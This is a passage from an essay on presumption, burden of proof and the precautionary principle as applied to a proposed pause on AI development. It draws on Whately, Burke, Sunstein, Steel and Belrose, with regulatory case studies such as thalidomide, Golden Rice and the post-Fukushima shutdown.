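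None of this protects the current trajectory as such. A laboratory or a research tradition may be a valuable existing thing, and a pause that broke it up would destroy something of value, but halving the speed of its work would not. Defending continued growth as "how things are" is also hard to reconcile with Cohen's principle, because growth often replaces existing things with more valuable ones. In discussing markets, the blog On Assholes similarly argues that people can't both shield valuable things from serious risk and expose them to it to get richer.

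Quigley's account comes closest to protecting an expected future. If someone has spent years designing her dream house, there is special reason to build her that house instead of a slightly better one she has never imagined. Similarly, a patient who has organised her hopes around a particular treatment may have a claim that it should arrive. However, people can form this kind of attachment only to something definite that they know in detail, and few people are attached in this way to AI improving at last year's rate.

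## Precaution, presumption and the burden of proof

The burden of proof decides which side wins when neither has made a convincing case. If the evidence on an AI pause is unclear, development continues when the pause's supporters carry the burden and stops when the developers do. A rule about who must justify what can therefore set a baseline that nobody has defended.

### Whately and Burke on what already exists

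Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century English churchman and logician, gave a classic account of presumption in *Elements of Rhetoric*. In his sense, a claim has a presumption in its favour if it stands until somebody gives a sufficient reason against it, whether or not the claim is likely to be true. Courts presume that a prisoner is innocent without supposing that most prisoners are. Whately thought there was a presumption in favour of every existing institution, because change isn't good in itself and whoever wants a change should give a reason for it. In his view, a critic must show both that the present arrangement is inconvenient and that something better is possible.

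But he also recognised a presumption against restrictions. Someone who wants to lift one can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders must prove that it is necessary.

Both sides of the dispute over AI can use these rules. Building a superintelligence would change the current state, while a law against it would change the current trajectory and add a restriction. Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, calls the system arbitrary and thinks Whately devised it to justify his own religious beliefs. Whately's motives don't matter much here, but the charge of arbitrariness has some merit, since who bears the burden of proof depends on which part of the status quo we consider first.

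Whately's reason for the presumption is also rather weak. If change isn't good in itself, it follows only that a change with no benefits isn't worth making. Anyone who counts transition costs has already allowed for that.

The presumption of innocence rests on the relative harm of two errors, which is a better foundation than the status quo. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A jury should then convict only if the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The threshold would be the same even if everyone started out in prison and trials decided whom to release. The same reasoning can put a burden on AI developers. If wrongly building a system is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding it back, they should build it only if the chance of disaster is below 1/21, or about 5 percent. That burden comes from the stakes, so it applies whichever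 option is the default.

The argument from long survival is different, because it treats the age of an arrangement as evidence. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Burke urged great caution before pulling down anything that had served society for ages. In a passage that *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract* reprints, he gave thanks for England's "sullen resistance to innovation" and said that no discoveries remained to be made in morality. But he didn't oppose all change, and he supported the American Revolution.

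The longer an arrangement has lasted, the more its survival suggests that it is good. Suppose that in any year people have a 2 percent chance of abandoning a harmful arrangement and a 1 percent chance of abandoning a good one. A good arrangement is then about 2.8 times as likely as a harmful one to last a century, but only 1.03 times as likely to last three years. Neither a technology that people are still building nor the current pace of AI development has a long record of survival.

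The best Burkean argument against a pause is probably that the freedom to invent things is itself an old institution with a very good record. However, the same tradition includes licences for drugs and nuclear reactors, so it doesn't clearly favour leaving AI alone. Our record of surviving past inventions also couldn't include one that killed everyone, since we wouldn't be here to observe it.

### Two principles with opposite burdens

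The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules for dealing with uncertain dangers. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the statement also requires people to examine every alternative, including no action.

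The philosopher Max More drew up an opposing rule, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), after a conference of technology enthusiasts had criticised precaution.

| | Wingspread Statement | Proactionary principle |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the burden of proof | Whoever proposes the activity | Whoever proposes a restriction |
| Harms that science hasn't established | Can justify precautions | Come after known and proven threats |
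| Benefits lost through restriction | No explicit mention | Count as fully as direct effects |
| Limits on restrictions | People must examine the alternatives | Proportionate to the probable harm, with a later review |

Max More complains that precaution shifts the burden of proof illegitimately, but his own proactionary principle shifts it back. He argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable. That is a good reason to count the loss of freedom against a restriction, but it doesn't determine how much evidence the restriction needs.

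More also asks people to treat natural and technological risks alike, which fits the weak form of the symmetry assumption. Other parts of his principle are less even-handed, because they put immediate threats ahead of distant ones and discount harms that people could adapt to. These rules may suit a new pesticide, whose effects people can watch and correct, but not a danger like human extinction. More argues that wide use of precaution would have deprived us of X-rays, electricity and clean water, but he has picked technologies we already know turned out well.

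Holbrook and Briggle (2013) suggest in *Knowing and acting* that how much people think we should know before acting depends on what they stand to gain. In their fossil fuel example, companies profit from acting early, while people worried about their water would rather wait. With AI, patients as well as shareholders could gain from acting early.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. He objects to a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He argues that this version gives no guidance at all, which differs from the usual complaint that it would be too strict.

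1. The strong principle forbids an activity that might do serious harm.
2. Restricting the activity might also do serious harm. People may lose its benefits, turn to a more dangerous substitute, or become poorer and therefore less healthy.
3. The principle therefore forbids the restriction too.
4. Doing nothing leaves the original risk in place, so the principle forbids that as well.

One of Sunstein's examples is a proposal to tighten the American limit on arsenic in drinking water, which would have cost more than $200 million a year and prevented between 5 and 112 deaths. By one disputed estimate, every $7.25 million spent on regulation causes one death, which would mean about 28 deaths a year. The stricter limit might therefore save many lives on balance or lose some. Sunstein doesn't endorse the estimate, but his argument only requires that it might be right, because the strong precautionary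 principle applies whenever harm is possible.

Sunstein thinks so many people find the precautionary principle useful because they notice only some of the risks. Loss aversion makes them see a technology's new dangers and overlook the benefits they would forgo without it. Many also believe that nature is basically benign. Someone who calls for precaution against genetically modified crops may be counting possible damage to ecosystems but not the people who might live longer with cheaper and healthier food. In each case, the person takes the current state as the baseline and disregards its dangers.

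Supporters of a pause on AI can mistakenly leave out deaths from disease, and opponents can make a similar mistake by leaving out the danger from AI.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule that makes companies research the dangers of their own products. This answers part of Sunstein's objection, because a rule about who does the research doesn't forbid anything. The rule is also sensible because a company usually knows its product best. But regulators still have to decide what happens when the research is inconclusive, and Sunstein's objection still applies to that decision.

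### Steel's reply

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel rejects several easier answers. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the principle applies, for example, doesn't help if the side effects of a precaution also meet that minimum. Saying that avoiding harm matters more than doing good also fails, because a regulation is itself a government action, so any harm it causes is harm the government had a duty to avoid.

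His own answer starts from the idea that every use of the principle must specify how bad the harm has to be, how much evidence for it is needed, and what precaution to take. He then adds two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

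Climate change shows how the implications of the precautionary principle depend on which harm it is meant to prevent. Many millions of people could suffer severely from climate change, whereas an effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. If the harm is defined as "catastrophe", the principle supports the tax and gives no reason to oppose it, because a loss of that size isn't a catastrophe. If the harm is defined as "any serious economic loss", the principle may count against the tax as well as for it.

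Steel has a good answer to the claim that strong precaution forbids everything. But much then depends on the details people specify when they apply the principle. For example, his consistency requirement would lead to different verdicts on a one-year AI pause, depending on which harm triggers precaution.

| Harm that triggers precaution | Does the pause pass the consistency requirement? |
|---|---|
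| Human extinction | Yes, unless the pause could plausibly lead to extinction in some other way |
| Millions of deaths | No, if AI could plausibly have prevented that many deaths in the year |
| Permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Only if the pause has no plausible chance of becoming permanent |

A supporter of the pause will prefer the first row and an opponent the second. Each needs to explain why the level of harm in their row is the right one. Otherwise, they are still choosing a baseline, but through their definition of a catastrophe.

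A critical review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes the related complaint that Steel leaves terms such as "catastrophe" unclear and appears to count any damage that takes a long time to repair as irreversible. The review also warns that the same danger could be counted up to three times. Scientists would apply cautious standards of evidence to genetically modified crops, governments would tell regulators to be cautious, and the regulators would then choose a cautious rule to apply to the scientists' report. This seems a real risk, since each group might add a safety margin without knowing that the others had done so.

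### Belrose's argument about AI

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, the researcher Nora Belrose began her case against a pause with the burden of proof. She argued that we don't pause most new technologies, so people who want to pause this one must show that the benefits clearly and significantly outweigh the drawbacks.

A commenter called this an invalid deduction and thought we should favour a pause if its expected benefits even slightly exceed its expected costs. We may have been wrong not to pause some other technologies, and few of them had such a large potential downside.

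Someone who agreed with Belrose answered with a thought experiment. An adviser to a country's leader concludes that censoring a radical professor would do slightly more good than harm, and the leader can't find a mistake in the analysis. The leader should probably still refuse, because such analyses easily miss things like the effect on other professors, and a general rule against censorship is more reliable. The respondent argued that we should likewise have a rule against banning technologies on the basis of abstract arguments, and break it only for strong evidence.

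The commenter replied with the example of a gun that has a 51 percent chance of firing in the hunter's face and a 49 percent chance of killing the tiger the hunter needs to eat. A hunter should put the gun down if those odds really are their best estimate, but if they think estimates of this kind are biased in one direction, they should correct the estimate before acting on it.

The commenter is right about the logic. Suppose that earlier studies of bans overstated the net benefit by 15 units on average. If a new study finds a benefit of 10, our best estimate is a loss of 5, and we should oppose the ban. If it finds a benefit of 100, our best estimate is a gain of 85. In effect, we require a study to find a benefit of more than 15 before we support a ban, but this threshold corrects for a known error, and it would be lower if studies also understated the harms of new technology. Belrose's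 defender also has a practical point, because nobody has measured the error for AI, and a simple rule may work better than a guess.

The rarity of pauses is some evidence against any particular one. Suppose one technology in a hundred deserves a pause. If we know nothing else about a new technology, the chance that it deserves one is 1 percent. But suppose many of its developers warn that it might kill everyone, and such warnings are 50 times as common for technologies that deserve a pause as for those that don't. That chance then rises to about one in three. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters which technologies we compare AI with.

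Little of Belrose's case depends on who has the burden of proof. She argues that a pause would make catastrophe more likely by cutting safety researchers off from better models, causing a sudden jump in capability when it ended, and driving research underground or abroad. If she is right, supporters of a pause would lose the argument even if the burden of proof were on her.

### Coercion and the current trajectory

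When the commenter compared a pause to putting down a gun, Belrose's defender said the two were different. Existing law doesn't require a pause, and a new rule that binds everyone needs some justification. Few people would have wanted to hold back bicycles until somebody had proved them safe.

This reply combines two presumptions. One is against coercion and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to force other people to do something. The other favours whatever course is already under way. They are easy to confuse because both count against a new law against AI development. If such a law were already in force, though, the first would still count against it, while the second would favour keeping it.

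| Situation | Who must justify their position, if we presume against coercion | Who must justify it, if we presume in favour of the present course |
|---|---|---|
| No pause exists, and legislators propose a compulsory one | Supporters of the pause | Supporters of the pause |
| A compulsory pause is in force, and someone proposes lifting it | Supporters of the pause | Whoever wants to lift it |
| A company decides by itself to slow down | Nobody | The company |
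| A government proposes to make companies speed up | The government | The government |

The second row works as a default swap. Someone who objects to coercion should want supporters of a pause to keep justifying it for as long as it lasts. If she would demand proof from the people who want to lift it, her original objection was a defense of the status quo. Whately's presumption against restrictions gives the same answer as the presumption against coercion, since he applied it to existing restrictions.

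The third row matters because several of the delays of 2026 were voluntary. Anthropic didn't force anyone when it postponed its training run, so an objection to coercion doesn't apply. A critic can still call the decision bad, but needs an argument about its results.

A presumption against coercion is reasonable, but its strength depends on what people want to do. It is especially strong for speech, partly because officials have a motive to silence their critics and partly because others can answer a bad argument. It is weaker when a project might kill people who never agreed to it. Haggstrom's demand for consent expresses a presumption against imposing such risks. Neither presumption depends on the status quo, so even someone who gives the status quo no weight has to weigh the developers' freedom against everyone else's claim not to be endangered.

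### Stricter rules for new risks

American law has often assigned the burden of proof by whether a risk is old or new. *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes the two systems. For old risks, an agency sets standards, and people may carry on as before until it produces evidence of harm and tells them to change. For new risks, an agency screens products, and nobody may sell one until they have convinced the agency that it is acceptable.

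The difference between setting standards and screening new products shows when nobody knows how dangerous something is. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency had to show that benzene posed a significant risk before tightening the limit on it. The Food and Drug Administration, by contrast, could refuse a new food additive if its maker hadn't proved it safe. Screening was also much less sensitive to cost. A standard for cotton dust left an estimated 15 percent of textile workers with a lung disease, because a stricter one would have cost the industry too much. Under screening, a company that had to spend $20 million on tests would never submit a safe pesticide that could earn it only $19 million.

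Huber argues that putting the burden of proof on new products can make life more dangerous, since most of them replace older ones. The FDA couldn't approve the sweetener aspartame just for being safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. It banned a plastic bottle because traces of a carcinogen leached into the drink, without considering the tens of thousands of injuries caused by exploding glass bottles.

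Some of the unequal treatment is sensible, because closing an existing factory costs more than not building one. Huber accepts that these transition costs exist, but thinks Congress gives them too much weight. Workers and customers complain when they lose something, while people who would have benefited from a product that never appeared don't know what they missed. He goes too far in saying that new technologies are almost uniformly safer than the ones they replace, but his proposal to compare each new product with whatever people would use instead doesn't depend on that claim. Congress has reduced the unequal treatment since he wrote, for example with a 2016 law that requires regulators to review chemicals already in use.

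The Sanders and Casar bill would bring screening to advanced AI. Huber's comparison is harder to make there because superintelligence isn't a substitute for one existing product. It might remove some dangers, such as disease, while adding new kinds.

### What caution has cost and prevented

Steel argues from history that too little precaution has often done severe harm, while there are relatively few cases in which too much has delayed useful technologies. That may be right, but such a count is likely to miss the harm done by caution. Doctors can identify people who became ill from asbestos, but nobody can name the patients whom an unavailable drug would have saved. Economists have to estimate these losses by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

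In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) estimated that a decade's delay in approving Golden Rice, which was engineered to provide vitamin A, led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India. Using a model that included option value, they also inferred that the government must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year from the rice to justify waiting. The estimate of years lost is a projection, since Indians weren't eating the rice, and it assumes the rice was available from about 2000. The first version provided little vitamin A, and scientists didn't announce a much richer one until 2005. Some of the delay was therefore probably technical, and the losses from caution alone would be smaller.

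After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and burned more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices more in some regions than in others. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used these differences to estimate the effect on deaths. People used less electricity where it cost more, and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in cities with 28 percent of the population. If the effect was the same elsewhere, the national total would be roughly 4,600.

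They conclude that the shutdown killed more people than the accident did, even including deaths from the evacuation. But a government needs to compare the deaths from a shutdown with the benefit of a lower chance of another accident, which might have been worse, rather than with the deaths from an accident that has already happened. The estimate of deaths from the shutdown may also be too low, because it covers only the effect of higher prices and leaves out any deaths from dirtier air.

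Drug approval allows a more exact test of where the burden of proof should lie. The usual American standard allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. A stricter standard lets through fewer ineffective drugs but, in a trial of the same size, rejects more drugs that work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which standard would do patients the least expected harm, using American data on the death and disability that each disease causes.

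| Disease | Usual standard | Standard with the least expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 2.5% | 23.9 to 27.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 2.5% | 1.2 to 1.5% |

For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the usual standard is about ten times too strict. For prostate cancer, it is about twice as lenient as it should be. The exact figures depend on how one weighs side effects against the disease, but it makes sense to accept weaker evidence when the disease is deadlier and good treatments are scarce. Like the jury's 91 percent, the corrected standards are based on the harm each kind of mistake does, and they can favour either approving a treatment or withholding it.

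Thalidomide is the best-known case in which delay prevented harm. A West German company began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Late in 1961, doctors abroad connected the drug with severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, although the company had already given trial tablets to nearly 20,000 Americans. If the company had sold the drug freely, there would probably have been thousands of cases.

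Kelsey didn't know about the birth defects when she began asking questions about thalidomide, and her early concerns included nerve damage. Her caution protected Americans because women in other countries were taking the drug, and the harm came to light there. If every country had waited without doing better tests, regulators would have learned much less. The delay also did Americans little harm, because they had other sedatives. A similar delay for an effective pancreatic cancer drug would have harmed patients far more.
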